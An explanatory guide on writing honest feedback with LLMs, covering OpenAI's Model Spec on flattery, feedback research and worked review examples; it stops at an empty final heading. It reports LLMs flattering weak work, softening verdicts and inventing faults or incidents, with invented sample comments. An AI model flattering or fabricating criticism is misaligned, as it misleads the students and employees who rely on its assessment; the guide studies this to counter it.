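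OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. The model should be truthful about what it knows and what it is unsure of. It should also approach questions objectively unless explicitly asked for a particular perspective, and should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). According to the new text, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes that passage and judges the new edition similar to the old one overall.

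In an older edition, published about a year before, OpenAI (2025) says that when users ask for a critique, the model should act as "a firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". It also forbids the model to tell white lies or withhold a fact that would materially change the user's understanding.

One of its examples shows how low the standard can be. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables, and the bad response praises it without mentioning this. The approved response mentions the pattern, but only after a paragraph of compliments and a suggestion about imagery, and then it calls the poem "unique and evocative". That does no harm to somebody sharing a joke, but a student assigned to write a traditional haiku would have to search the feedback for the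 one fact that decides her mark.

In that edition, the rules on lying and flattery are defaults that explicit instructions from an employer or user can override. A school that adds "never tell students their work is poor" to its prompt may therefore lose the honest feedback it was counting on. If a system seems too flattering, the prompt is the first thing to check.

Published guidance also describes an aim that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully meet, Newsroom America reports. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests the company introduced in March 2026 to measure how well they meet it. Those tests cover the Model Spec in general, so they can't replace a trial on a school's own essays or an employer's own reviews.

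### A procedure that puts the verdict first

The following procedure applies once the score is settled. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but each step addresses a failure described above.

1. **State the verdict in the first lines.** Give the result, the standard and any consequence, as in "42 out of 100. The pass mark is 50, so you need to resubmit by Friday." If the work has no mark, say how far it is from ready: "This draft doesn't answer the question yet." Ideally, software should fill in this sentence from the recorded score, so that the LLM has no chance to soften it.

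2. **Tie each claim to evidence.** This applies to criticisms and compliments as much as to scores. If the AI can't quote the words or give the place, it should leave the claim out.

3. **Rank the problems.** Name the fault that cost most first, and say that it did. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant, argues that a student is sometimes better off hearing about the most fundamental error than about every slip. But a summative comment has to mention every fault that changed the result, or the recipient can't understand or challenge it.

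4. **State uncertainty where it exists.** "I couldn't open the second chart, so I haven't judged your conclusion about costs" is useful because the recipient can act on it. Sprinkling "perhaps" over every sentence isn't. OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer below a confident right one, and a confident wrong answer last of all, so the hedges should go only where the doubt is.

5. **Praise only what can be pointed to.** "Your table makes the trend easy to see" passes. "Great effort!" doesn't, because the AI saw the work and not the effort. If there is nothing specific to praise, the comment can do without it.

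Opening with the verdict can backfire, because some people will read "42 out of 100" and stop, or be too upset to take in the rest. For practice work, that is a good reason to leave out the number, but not a reason to hide a serious problem with the draft. For work that counts, the recipient will look for the verdict anyway, so it may as well come first. Gentler wording can help people keep reading without changing the result.

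An easy way to check whether comments show how good the work is is to remove the scores from 30 comments on work of varied quality and ask two colleagues to guess each score from the comment alone. If they guess similar scores for work that earned 2 and work that earned 6, the comments don't make the verdict clear. Colleagues who know the subject may notice hints that students would miss, so it helps to ask a few students as well.

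### One weak answer, two comments

Suppose an exam asks what test-driven development is and why programmers use it. In this method, programmers write a small test, see it fail, and only then write the code that makes it pass. A student answers:

> In test-driven development you write the whole program and then test it at the end, so it has no bugs. Many companies use it.

An LLM gives this 2 out of 10 and comments:

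> This is a good start! You cover why testing matters and mention that companies use this approach. You could also explain the red-green-refactor cycle and add an example.

This invented comment follows the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found. It has praise, a missing item and a suggestion, and it overlooks the fact that the student has the method backwards. She could memorise the phrase "red-green-refactor", add it to her answer and go on believing that the tests come last. Nothing in the comment suggests a 2, either. Here is a version that follows the procedure:

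> This answer gets 2 out of 10, and the pass mark is 5. The main problem is the order. You wrote that programmers "write the whole program and then test it at the end", but in this method they write each test before the code it checks. A smaller problem is that testing can't guarantee "no bugs", because a test only catches the faults it is written to detect. You are right that the aim is fewer bugs. To practise, you could write down the first three steps for building a function that adds two numbers, starting with the test.

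The second comment is nearly four times as long, which adds a lot of reading if a student has 20 of them. If it has to be shorter, the point about bugs should be cut first and the point about the order last. It needs no hedging, because the error is plain from the student's own words. Its one compliment is modest, but she can rely on it.

### When the AI invents faults

Telling an AI to be harsh so that it doesn't flatter can easily go too far. An LLM asked for "three serious weaknesses" will usually supply three, even when the work has none. None of the studies above tested models under such instructions, but LLMs produce false criticism even without them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, describes an LLM marking a student's answer of €0.30 wrong when the reference answer was 30 cents. In another case, the LLM brought birds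 and fish into its feedback on a question about owners of dogs and cats.

The results from Spain may show a milder version of the same habit. DeepSeek and Qwen suggested improvements in about 90% of all their comments but in no more than 77% of those on the weakest answers. So they must have made suggestions more often on better answers, which needed them less. Even a suggestion may reasonably make a student with a nearly perfect answer wonder what she did wrong.

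An error does more harm when the recipient can't spot it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), another study of statistics teaching, cites research by Li and colleagues (2023) in which students found it harder to notice when feedback wrongly approved a mistake than when it made other errors. The student with the 30 cents has a right answer to check against, so she will probably realise that she was right and be annoyed. An employee who reads that her reports "lack strategic depth" has no such answer, and if the claim is false she may spend a year trying to fix a problem she doesn't have.

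To detect invented faults, give the AI excellent work. Choose about 40 pieces in which two experts, working separately, found nothing seriously wrong. Then make a copy of each and plant one serious error in it, such as a conclusion that contradicts the data. The copies are necessary because an AI that praises everything would pass a test made up only of excellent work. Run all 80 pieces in random order under each prompt, and have someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which comment check every serious criticism against the work. The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

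| Instruction to the AI | Planted errors found, out of 40 | Excellent pieces with an invented serious fault, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| "Be encouraging" | 18 | 1 |
| "Be brutally honest" | 36 | 14 |
| "Report any serious fault you can quote. There may be none." | 34 | 2 |

Here the brutal prompt finds two more real errors than the last one but also produces 12 more false accusations. Some people might accept that for a private practice draft, but nobody should accept it for an annual review. The test is also rough because it covers only 40 pieces. Even if the AI invented no serious faults in them, its true rate of doing so could be as high as about 7%.

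The checker should look at each disputed criticism before calling it invented, because the AI sometimes finds a real fault that both experts missed. The checker should also count trivial complaints separately. A comment like "The second paragraph could be tighter" is rarely false, but if the AI makes it about nearly every excellent piece, it isn't responding to the work.

The AI needs to be allowed to say that it found nothing to improve. Many appraisal forms have a compulsory box for "areas for improvement", which forces the AI to write something there. For an excellent report, the whole comment could be, "This meets every criterion at the top level. Your estimate on page 4 was the hardest part, and you showed how you checked it. I found no serious faults."

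## Judging the work rather than the person

An employee who reads "three of your five totals are wrong" knows what to fix. If she reads "you are careless", she has to guess, and she may think about herself instead of the spreadsheet. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s that this shift of attention helps explain why feedback sometimes makes people's work worse.

### Why feedback can backfire

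Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi argued for judging the work rather than the person in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of 131 studies. On average, people who got feedback did better than people who got none, with an effect size of 0.41 according to a summary by the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa). But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons.

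In *The Power of Feedback*, Hattie and Timperley (2007) give slightly different figures for the same meta-analysis, with an average effect of 0.38 across 470 comparisons, 32% of them negative. Chance explains some of those negative results, but not most of them. There were about 50 observations per comparison, and if feedback always had a true effect of 0.38, a study with 25 people in each group would still get a negative result about 9% of the time.

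Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback moves a person's attention between three levels. A new typist might think about where to put her fingers, about whether she is reaching her target speed, or about whether her boss thinks she is stupid. The closer her attention gets to herself, they argue, the less the feedback helps. Hattie and Timperley list some of the comparisons behind this, with the average effect of feedback in each case:

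| Feature of the feedback | Present | Absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Meant to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Praise for the task | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Reports change since the last attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The results for threat and discouragement fit the theory well, but they come from comparing different studies. Those with threatening feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having harder tasks. Feedback on very complex tasks had almost no effect on average (0.03). The result for praise supports the theory less than it seems to, because it concerns praise for the task, not the person. The computers dated from the mid-1990s or earlier, so their advantage may not extend to an LLM that writes like a person.

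Hattie and Timperley averaged a dozen meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.79, but that method can count the same study several times. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) went back to the individual studies, including the educational ones that Kluger and DeNisi had used, and removed the duplicates. Their average effect was 0.48, or 0.55 with 35 extreme values included, and 17% of the effects were negative.

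More informative feedback had larger effects. Rewards and punishments had an average effect of 0.24, corrections 0.46, and feedback that also helped students monitor their own learning 0.99. The last figure comes from only 42 results and is probably too high, since published articles in the collection reported larger effects than unpublished dissertations. Wisniewski and colleagues sorted feedback by how informative it was, not by whether it drew attention to the self, so their results are good evidence for saying more about the work but don't directly test Kluger and DeNisi's explanation.

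Evidence from workplaces is less orderly. *A 25-Year Review of Research on Feedback in Organizations* (2024) concludes that the research has not yet made "coherent and cumulative progress", partly because researchers define feedback so differently.

### Four levels of feedback

Hattie and Timperley divide feedback into four levels. For the failed lab report from the first section, with its missing sample size and contradictory conclusion, a comment at each level might be:

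| Level | What the comment is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is right | "Your conclusion contradicts your table." |
| Process | How to do such work | "Write the conclusion with the table beside you, and check each claim against a row." |
| Self-regulation | How the student checks her own work | "You know what a method section needs, so mark yours against the rubric before you hand it in." |
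| Self | The student | "You are a great student." |

Hattie and Timperley argue in "The Power of Feedback" that comments about the self are the least effective because they contain almost nothing the student can use. Comments on the task help, but often only with that task. In one study the paper cites, students improved only on the questions they had received feedback on. Comments on process and self-regulation are more likely to carry over to the next report. Adding personal praise to comments on the task, as in "Good boy, that is correct", weakens them.

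They also describe a 1988 study by Ruth Butler in which students who got only comments learned more than those who got marks, with or without comments. Many students treat a mark as a remark about themselves, even though it isn't one. This is another reason to leave marks off practice work.

The levels of feedback overlap in practice. Hattie and Timperley give "Great effort" as an example of feedback about the self, but say on the same page that praise directed at effort can help.

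### Praising ability or effort

The best-known experiments on this are by Mueller and Dweck (1998). Children solved some puzzles, and the experimenter told them they had done well. The experimenter also told some that they must be clever and others that they must have worked hard. Everyone did badly on a much harder set, then tried another easier set. According to Hattie and Timperley, the children praised for ability cared more about looking good than about learning, and after the failure they performed worse and enjoyed the puzzles less.

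The effect has not replicated reliably. Li and Bates (2019) tested more than 600 Chinese children and found little or no support for the idea that believing ability can improve helps children cope with failure. Researchers also dispute how much it helps to teach students this closely related belief. Sisk and colleagues (2018) found that programmes teaching it raised school results by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations. Defenders reply that struggling students gain more than the average. These programmes consist of lessons rather than praise, so they are indirect evidence about what to write in a comment.

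Other research complicates the advice to praise effort. Hattie and Timperley cite evidence that crediting either effort or ability can increase engagement, and suggest that ability becomes the more believable explanation as a learner improves. In experiments by Meyer and colleagues, older students took praise after a success to mean that the teacher thought their ability was low, and criticism after a failure to mean that the teacher thought it was high. Younger children drew the opposite conclusions.

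Calling people "clever" is worth avoiding because it doesn't help them repeat what they did, though I wouldn't build a system on the claim that the word harms them. An AI can't vouch for "you worked hard" either, but it can safely praise a method visible in the work, for example by writing "you tested the formula on a case where you already knew the answer".

### Which levels LLMs use

The researchers behind *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* sorted 276 of GPT-4's comments by Hattie and Timperley's levels, after dividing the task level into three. The comments were on four questions from a mock statistics exam that 70 students took in Munich:

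| What the comment did | Level | Share of comments | Share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained why the answer was right or wrong | Task | 97% | 43% |
| Stated whether it was right or wrong | Task | 90% | 13% |
| Praised or otherwise evaluated the student | Self | 68% | 3% |
| Suggested a way to approach the work | Process | 60% | 16% |
| Explained the underlying concept | Task | 44% | 21% |
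| Helped the student to check her own work | Self-regulation | 21% | 4% |

Nearly all of the 68% was short phrases such as "Well done!", which don't judge anyone's character, and the platform's standing instructions required GPT-4 to "consistently use positive, motivating language", so the figure is less bad than it looks. The shortage of advice on how students can check their own work matters more, because students in a course of about 300 mostly work alone.

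GPT-4's feedback was also inconsistent. Three students gave the same incomplete answer to a question about averages, leaving out the mode (the most frequent value). GPT-4 explained to two of them what the different averages have in common, but gave the third only a list of the correct options and a reminder to read every option.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026) tested seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 35 lesson plans by groups of trainee teachers in Italy. Every model included praise in all 35 of its responses. No model corrected errors in more than 5 responses, although most models often criticised the content or structure. Each model asked the trainees a question in only 5 to 12 responses.

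That count includes praise for the work, such as its clear structure, so it doesn't show that the models flattered the trainees personally. The counts are also rough, because GPT-4o coded the feedback and the paper uses the same sentence about a classroom debate as an example of two kinds of criticism.

Neither study suggests that LLMs often describe a person's character unprompted, but a manager can easily make them do it. For Textio's *ChatGPT writes performance feedback* (2023), an employee of the company, which sells software for writing workplace feedback, gave an early version of ChatGPT prompts such as "Write feedback for a bubbly receptionist". The feedback was full of clichés and had no examples. ChatGPT knew nothing about the receptionist's work, so it would have had to invent any examples.

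### Personality comments in staff reviews

Human managers often comment on personality too. HR Brew's *Race and gender stereotypes permeate in performance reviews, study finds* reports on Textio's analysis of 23,000 performance reviews and survey of 450 workers. Women were 22% more likely than men to get feedback on their personality. In the survey, 78% of women and 11% of men said they had been called emotional in a review. Half of the white and Asian men said they had been called intelligent, compared with fewer than 20% of Black and Hispanic workers.

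Textio profits if employers worry about this problem, and its figures are hard to interpret. "22% more likely" could mean 12% of women compared with 10% of men, or 61% compared with 50%. The survey relied on people's memories of old reviews, and an insult may be easier to remember than a bland sentence. Textio also reports that 76% of high-performing women got negative feedback, compared with 2% of high-performing men. That gap is so extreme that it needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

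There is some academic evidence of a narrower difference. Smith, Rosenstein and colleagues (2019) studied about 81,000 evaluations of more than 4,000 people in the US military, in which raters chose from a list of 89 leadership attributes. Women and men got similar numbers of positive attributes, but women got more negative ones, although they did not differ on objective measures of performance. The raters' form consisted of trait words, so an employer that wants fewer personality comments should look at its own form before blaming its managers.

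### A procedure for rewriting

Managers and teachers can use the following steps on their own drafts or on an AI's. The steps follow from the research on informative feedback, but nobody seems to have tested them as a set.

1. Find every word or phrase that describes what the person is like. Besides adjectives such as "careless", look for phrases such as "a natural leader" and "needs to care more".
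2. Ask what somebody observed. The answer should be an action or a feature of the work, with a date or a place in the text.
3. State the effect on the work or on other people.
4. Name the next step.
5. If nobody observed anything, delete the claim.

Here are four examples, with invented details:

| Draft | What the writer observed | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "Not a team player" | She changed shared code twice in March without warning a colleague | "On 3 and 17 March you changed the billing code without telling Omar, and he lost about a day redoing his work. Please post in the team channel before you change shared code." |
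| "Brilliant" | She found a billing error by comparing two sets of records | "You compared the invoices with the delivery notes and found that we had paid for freight twice, which saved $40,000. Please show the team how you did it in June." |
| "Careless" | Three of five quotations in an essay don't match the source | "Three of your five quotations differ from the book, so a reader can't trust the other two. Check each one against the page before you resubmit." |
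| "Lacks commitment" | Nothing the manager can recall | Deleted |

The rewrite about the billing code is easier to act on than "not a team player", and easier to dispute. The employee could have done little more than deny the original comment, but she can reply to the rewrite that Omar was on leave on 3 March, or that he had asked for the change.

Some employees will miss being called "brilliant" in a review. A manager who means it can still say it in person, but the written review should contain feedback that the employee and their colleagues can use.

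If a manager lowered an employee's rating because he thought she "lacks commitment", he has to reconsider the rating as well as delete the phrase. Otherwise she is left with a low score and no stated reason, which is worse than an unfair reason she can challenge. If he still suspects that she lacks commitment, he can watch for evidence for and against it over the next few months.

An LLM can find the words that describe an employee's character and search the manager's notes for evidence, but it may invent a plausible incident if it finds none. The manager could tell it: "List each phrase about her character and quote the evidence for it from my notes. If there is none, ask me. Do not supply an example yourself." An employer can test this by putting "lacks commitment" into notes that contain no evidence for it and seeing whether the AI asks a question or makes up a missed deadline.

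### Hard cases

Sometimes a person's conduct is part of the job. A receptionist has to make visitors feel welcome, and a supervisor has to treat her staff decently, so a review would be incomplete without this. The employer should decide in advance which behaviour the job requires and describe it in the rubric. "Greets visitors before they have to ask for help" is a fair requirement, and a quiet receptionist can meet it as well as a bubbly one. Company values such as "integrity" should also be described in terms of behaviour. A manager can report that an employee told a client about an overcharge before the client noticed it, without giving her a score for integrity.

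Feedback can also describe patterns across many pieces of work, since it would be silly to discuss the seventh late report as if it were the first. "You were late with 7 of the 12 reports due since January" describes a pattern without treating it as a character trait. The total matters, because 7 late reports out of 200 would hardly be worth mentioning. The kind of work also matters, because the person who gets the hardest reports may well be late most often.

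An AI that searches everyone's records will find some patterns that are due only to luck. Suppose 5% of the reports in a department contain a wrong total, and one analyst has made that mistake in 6 reports out of 40. An analyst with the average error rate would make at least 6 such mistakes in 40 reports about 1.4% of the time, so in a department of 70 such analysts, luck alone would produce about one record that bad. If the AI also looks for lateness, typos and missing charts, it will find more patterns that are due to chance. The manager should check whether the pattern continues in new work before calling it a habit.

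Guesses about motive or mood rarely belong in feedback. An employee who has stopped speaking in meetings may be bored, ill, looking for another job or tired of a colleague who interrupts her. The manager knows only that she spoke in one of the last six meetings, so the comment should state that and ask, "Is something making it harder to contribute?" An AI drafting the review should leave that question to the manager, because the employee may not want to tell a chatbot the answer. Intent does matter in some cases, such as a false expense claim. Those cases need an investigation, separate from the performance review, in which the employee can give her side.

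Comparison with colleagues is harder to rule out. Knowing that she ranks 14th of 20 doesn't help an employee write a better report, and Kluger and DeNisi's theory suggests that it will turn her attention to herself. But comparing pieces of work can make scores more accurate, and an employer with three bonuses for 20 people has to rank them somehow. The employer can use the comparison for scoring and leave it out of the advice. If the rank decides something, the employer should tell her once what it is, whom she was compared with and what it means for her: "The bonus went to the three people with the highest scores, and yours was fifth." For the rest of the feedback, her own earlier work is a better comparison. In Kluger and DeNisi's data, feedback that reported a change since the last attempt had about twice the effect of feedback that didn't.

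## Delivering criticism kindly

Criticism that addresses only the work can still hurt more than it needs to. An AI can be kind by changing the criticism's wording, order or setting to reduce the hurt. Changing the verdict can also reduce it, but turning a fail into a pass is leniency rather than kindness, however warm the wording.

A reviewer can also keep the verdict but expect less of the person afterwards. In 2012 Rattan, Good and Dweck asked 54 university students to imagine getting 65% on a calculus test and then talking to their professor. *Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck* (Bonilla, 2025) reproduces the script. In every version the professor called the student talented in general and expressed care. In the "comfort" version, the professor added that not everyone is a "math person" and promised easier tasks and fewer questions in class. In the "strategy" version, the professor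 suggested a tutor and promised harder tasks. A control group read only the caring words.

The students who read the comfort version felt less motivated and expected lower final grades than the other two groups. All three groups read the caring words, so those can't explain the difference. But the comfort version combined lower demands with a remark about ability, so it isn't clear which lowered the students' motivation and expectations. Nobody took a real test, either. An AI told to "be supportive" could easily make the same mistake by suggesting easier goals to a struggling employee. Her manager should decide whether to change her goals, after discussing it with her.

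### Praise before and after criticism

Many managers learn to put criticism between two compliments, a technique called the feedback sandwich. The order could matter if an early compliment changes how people feel about what follows. Kinne (2023) points out that it wouldn't matter if feedback were only information.

Recipients seem to like feedback sandwiches more than they benefit from them. *Feedback sandwiches affect perceptions but not performance* reports two studies, with 20 and 350 third-year medical students, in which fellow students wrote comments on their patient notes. The students thought sandwiches improved their later work, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

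Black college students also responded no better to a white reviewer's criticism of an essay when praise came first. This finding comes from laboratory experiments by Cohen and colleagues (1999), which *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) summarises.

The praise in a sandwich can also be empty. In *Sandwich feedback*, Prochazka, Ovcari and Durinik had a computer give some of their 91 students corrections on maths problems between two general compliments unrelated to their performance. Even if such compliments motivate people, an AI shouldn't use them, because a student who got every problem wrong would receive the same ones.

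When feedback opens with the verdict, the praise that follows is most useful where it shows the recipient what to leave alone. For example, "Keep the table as it is and rewrite the conclusion" compliments the table and keeps the recipient from changing a part that works.

### Hedged wording

People soften criticism most when the work is weakest. *Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026) analysed an online experiment from August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, in which 847 British participants each wrote a short essay about a picture. Ten evaluators graded each essay from 1 to 5. Most writers then read one evaluator's comments, but not the grade. Other evaluators explained their grades knowing the writer would never see the comments.

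The researchers had GPT-3.5 rate the tone of the comments from −1 to +1. For essays graded 1 or 2, the average was about −0.4 in confidential comments and about 0 in comments the writer would see. For essays graded 4 or 5 there was no such gap.

One evaluator who gave an essay a 3 called it "a good attempt" whose flow seemed "a bit muddled at times". The writer had expected an average grade of 2 and sensibly raised that estimate to 2.3 after reading the comment. Writers generally moved their estimates toward the hidden grade, by about 0.45 points for each point between that grade and what they had expected. They seem to have allowed for politeness, though they still adjusted too little to match their actual averages.

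That reassurance about human comments may not extend to an AI's. Readers can work out what polite comments mean because people's tone still becomes less positive as the work gets worse. In the Spanish study of computer science answers, the LLMs' tone varied much less with quality than the instructors' did. An employee may know from experience that her manager writes "a good attempt" about middling work, but she can't tell what the phrase means from a system that uses it for nearly everything.

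Benoît and colleagues measured overall tone, so their results don't show the effect of a single hedge such as "perhaps". The clearest danger is that a hedge makes a requirement sound optional. "You may want to consider confirming the address" leaves the choice to the agent, while "Please confirm the address" is just as polite and makes clear that the step is required. Being specific seems more useful than hedging. When writers in the experiment could revise their essays, those who received more concrete advice improved more.

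### Wise feedback

"Wise feedback" pairs criticism with high standards and a stated belief that the person can meet them. It is meant for people who have reason to suspect prejudice. A Black pupil whose white teacher covers her essay in corrections may wonder whether the teacher is responding to the essay or has a low opinion of Black pupils. If she suspects prejudice, she may ignore the corrections.

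Yeager and colleagues tested the idea in two small experiments at an American middle school, each with 22 Black and 22 white pupils aged 12 or 13. The pupils wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their white teachers commented on it as usual. The researchers then attached one of two notes at random, both in the teacher's handwriting. One said the teacher was giving the comments because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach ..." The other said they were "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The teachers didn't know which pupils got which note.

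In the first experiment, pupils could choose whether to revise. In the second, with new pupils a year later, the teachers required it, and the researchers compared the revised essays:

| Outcome | Pupils | High-expectations note | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised the essay | Black | 64% | 27% |
| Revised the essay | White | 82% | 64% |
| Score after revising, out of 15 | Black | 11.50 | 9.33 |
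| Score after revising, out of 15 | White | 12.13 | 11.55 |

The paper's headline figures for Black pupils in the first experiment, 71% and 17%, are adjusted for factors such as the quality of the first draft. The unadjusted figures correspond to about 7 out of 11 pupils and 3 out of 11. If the note had no effect, an unadjusted gap that large would appear about one time in five. The adjusted gap is only just statistically significant.

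The second experiment makes the finding more believable. Independent markers also gave higher scores to Black pupils who received the high-expectations note. Pupils of both races who got the note made nearly twice as many of the teacher's corrections (4.9 against 2.6). Yeager and colleagues emphasise the benefit to Black pupils, especially those who distrusted the school. But the note's effect on revising or on scores did not differ significantly between Black and white pupils in either experiment.

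Both parts of the message seem to matter. In the earlier laboratory work, mentioning high standards without the assurance didn't raise minority students' motivation, and neither did telling them they could do better without mentioning the standards.

*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) reports a later experiment that did not reproduce the benefit. In it, 94 undergraduates received either a wise message or a control message. The students already trusted their instructors and university, so there may have been little mistrust to remove. The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked.

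Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, write that the benefits "can be transformative", but they describe the field experiments behind this claim as small. The largest pilot of their course for training teachers in the method began with 36 teachers and measured changes in the teachers' confidence and understanding, not their students' marks. Wise feedback is therefore worth trying where trust is low, but its effects may be smaller than those in the table.

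### Can a machine give that assurance?

In a white paper for an AI equity initiative, the American education company Amplify (2024) proposed building wise feedback into its approach. An AI could easily add the wise feedback sentence to every comment, but it would often be untrue.

An AI can truthfully describe the standard, such as "this course asks for evidence behind every claim". But it needs grounds to tell a student "I know that you can reach them", because that is a claim about the student. Yeager and colleagues included only students with B and C averages, because they thought the note would seem insincere to those with Ds or Fs and out of place to those with As. An AI that gave everyone this assurance would also give it to the students the researchers left out.

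The teachers wrote identical notes in advance, but they knew their classes, and the pupils believed that a particular adult had made a judgment about them. An AI can offer evidence instead. It can say "You met this standard in March" if the records show it, or "Last year, 38 of the 50 students whose first drafts scored 5 to 7 passed after revising" if someone has counted. It is unknown whether these factual versions work as well as the teachers' notes. Better still, a teacher who believes a student can do it can add a sentence saying so herself.

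Sympathy raises the same problem. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) studied replies to people who had described a difficult situation. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) found, in nine studies with 6,282 people, that participants rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when the replies were labelled as human. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feelings and care.

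Those replies were about personal troubles, not appraisals. But the sentences that lose most from an AI label are largely the ones an AI has no business writing in a review, because they claim feelings or an acquaintance with the recipient that it can't back up. There is usually an honest sentence that does some of the same work:

| Sentence to avoid | What is wrong with it | Honest alternative |
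|---|---|---|
| "I know exactly how you feel." | The AI has no knowledge of her feelings | "This result may be disappointing." |
| "I'm so proud of you." | It claims a feeling and a relationship | "This draft fixes both faults from the last one." |
| "I've loved watching you grow." | It claims an acquaintance | "Your score has risen from 61 to 74 since June." |
| "We all believe in you." | Nobody has told the AI that | "You met this standard in March." |
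| "I'm always here for you." | It promises help that software can't give | "Dana can go through this with you on Tuesday." |

The last alternative is honest only if Dana has agreed to do it. A manager who signs an AI's draft also has to have any feelings it expresses, so the AI should leave the sentences about her feelings for her to write.

### Showing or hiding the number

Some large companies have dropped numerical ratings and now use only written reviews. Emily Zitek of Cornell University and her colleagues tested how employees react to this in four experiments with about 1,600 US workers, published in *Academy of Management Discoveries*. They compared reviews that had only numbers, only a narrative, or both (CFO, *Performance reviews under a microscope*, 2024).

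People considered a narrative without a numerical score the fairest form of feedback and felt less negatively judged by it, according to ScienceBlog's *The Performance Review Number That Overshadows Everything Else*. The researchers had thought combining the two might work best. Middling scores caused the strongest negative reactions, even when the accompanying text was the same. The narrative alone lost its advantage when the review was extremely positive or when the researchers tied the review to pay.

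An employee can find a review fair without knowing where she stands. A narrative may feel better partly because it lets a middling performer think she is doing well. In the experiment by Benoît and colleagues, essay writers could usually tell whether hidden grades were better or worse than they had expected, but that isn't precise enough for an employee whose pay rise depends on getting a 4 rather than a 3.

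Requiring a numerical rating can also make written feedback more honest. In *Narratives in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Stubbs gave supervisors reasons to make an employee look better or worse. The supervisors slanted their narratives accordingly, but less so when they also had to give a rating.

If the feedback is meant only to help the recipient improve, it is best to give written comments and no rating at all. If a rating exists and affects anything, the recipient should see it. An employer that wants a calmer conversation can discuss development separately, without ratings.

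How a score is displayed also affects how bad it looks. The American Marketing Association's *The Psychology of Feedback Design* (2025) describes nine experiments in which poor scores seemed less severe in a cumulative format, and a single bad score stood out more when each was shown separately. Employers should choose a format that fits the decision being made, and do so before they see anyone's results. If June's calls determine June's bonus, a yearly average would hide the relevant figure.

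### Amount, timing, privacy and the messenger

More detail can help people correct their work, but it takes longer to use. *It's Complicated* (2026) compared no LLM feedback, a comment on a single issue, and a fuller diagnosis in a live programming course. In the first of three periods, the odds that a student's next submission was correct were about 29% higher after a single-issue comment than after no feedback, and 52% higher after a diagnosis. Students resubmitted sooner after a single-issue comment and later after a diagnosis. The diagnosis had a smaller advantage in the second period, and neither kind of feedback clearly changed whether students eventually solved the problem. For practice work, a reasonable default is to raise one main issue at a time and provide the rest on request.

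The best time for criticism is when the recipient can still use it and someone is available to answer questions. An AI can send a bad result at 11 p.m. on a Friday, so the employer should limit the hours when it can send feedback.

Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, tested an AI agent based on GPT-4o mini that privately asked people for feedback on each other after a meeting. Just before the next meeting, it passed on the comments without names and helped each person set a goal. In a laboratory study with 28 people, speaking time became more balanced. But when ten people at a small consulting firm used the agent in their real meetings, they couldn't judge how credible a comment was without knowing who had made it. They ended up using the agent mostly for private reflection.

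Criticism should go only to the recipient, not to a team dashboard. People find it easier to criticize anonymously, but hiding the source makes the criticism harder to weigh. An employer should therefore use anonymous comments for reflection and base any decision with consequences on evidence the recipient can check.

Wang and colleagues found that on objective tasks, criticism from an AI motivated people more than criticism from a human, so an AI may be suitable for pointing out a missed step in a call. A person is still better when the result affects pay, because she can answer questions and change the result. She can also offer help. In a scenario experiment with 69 people by Zyberaj (2025), acceptance of feedback averaged 4.95 with coaching and 4.08 with negative feedback alone.

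A manager may also know how a particular employee takes criticism. In *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for* (Dunham, 2026), Anthony Belluccia of The Predictive Index argues that current AI tools lack this knowledge. His company sells behavioural assessments, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but a manager can use what she knows without buying anything or giving an AI a personality profile.

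### One review in three versions

Suppose a delivery company requires its call-centre agents to read every order change back to the caller before saving it, and allows them to miss this step in at most 10% of calls. Leila, one of the agents, missed it in 12 of 40 randomly sampled calls from June, or 30%.

The 95% interval for her true rate is about 18% to 45%, which is entirely above the standard. If she skipped only 10%, a random sample of 40 would contain 12 or more misses about 4 times in 10,000, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. The other details below are invented too.

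**Flattering version**

> Hi Leila, thank you for another fantastic month! Callers love your friendly manner, and you are such a valued part of the team. One tiny thing to keep in mind is that it can be helpful to confirm details where possible. We know how much you care about getting things right, so keep up the great work!

**Harsh version**

> You ignored the confirmation rule in over a third of your calls. This is basic. You are careless with customers' orders, you always rush, and you obviously didn't listen in training. If this doesn't stop immediately, there will be consequences.

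**Sound version**

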